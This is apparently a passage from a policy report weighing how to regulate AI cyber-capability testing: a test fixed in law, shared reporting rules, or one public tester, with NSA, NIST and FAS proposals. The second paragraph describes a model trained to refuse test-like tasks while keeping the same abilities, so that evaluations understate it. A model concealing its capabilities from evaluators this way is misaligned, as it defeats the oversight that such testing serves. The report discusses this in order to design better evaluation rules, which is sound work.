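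The main objection to naming a particular test in law is saturation, which took less than four months on ExploitBench. Developers might still be running the test long after it was saturated. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent some memorization but would not make them harder.

A compulsory test would also encourage gaming, especially if a high score led to restrictions. A company might train its model to refuse the kinds of tasks in the test while leaving similar abilities intact. Testers could reduce this risk by using a helpful-only version of the model, if the developer provided one.

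The same scaffold can help one model and hurt another, as on Cybench, so identical conditions do not guarantee a fair comparison. The International Network advises evaluators to score every model the same way, but to consider different prompts and settings if they want to find the most each model can do. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare models in one standard set-up or each model at its best.

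### Shared reporting rules

Under shared reporting rules, developers would keep their own tests but describe the conditions in the same way. They could replace saturated tests without waiting for a new law, and the extra cost would be small because they already have most of the information. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft guide, is similarly flexible and helps organisations design assessments for their own needs. This is more useful to a company choosing an AI system than to a regulator comparing several developers.

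The main weakness of reporting rules is that they can explain why two scores differ without making them comparable. If one developer reported 60% on a range without defenders and another reported 30% on a defended range, readers would know that the second test was probably harder, but not which model was more capable. The Frontier Model Forum says developers' results are hard to compare partly because there are no standard scaffolds or other standard methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

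Developers could also choose tests that make their models look safe. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies would find it harder to publish only favourable runs if outsiders had stable access to the same model. The wording of the rules would matter too. Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions. If reporting rules used similar language, companies could omit the most inconvenient details.

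### One public tester

A single public body could test every provider's models under the same conditions and replace its tests when they become too easy. It could also keep those tests private without asking the public to trust a company's account of its own model. AISI already does some of this, but it would need stronger legal powers, or the developers' continued goodwill, to cover every provider.

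One objection to public testing is its cost, because the tester would have to keep building ranges at least as hard as Zero Energy and secure enough to contain the models. But one shared programme might cost less overall than having every developer pay for its own ranges.

Secrecy is harder to address, and so is capture, where an agency comes to serve the interests of the organisations it oversees. A tester that relies on developers for early access may hesitate to criticise them. The NSA's interest in using the models could bias it in other ways, and secrecy would make either kind of bias hard for outsiders to detect.

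The Federation of American Scientists proposes an outside check on the NSA's work under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

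These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and restrictions on their outside work mean they do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. The assessors would be less independent of the government than of developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already funds their work, so they might be reluctant to challenge the NSA's methods.

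The proposal would also keep the benchmark classified, so the public still could not compare results. A public tester would need its own reporting rules, covering at least the conditions it could safely disclose.
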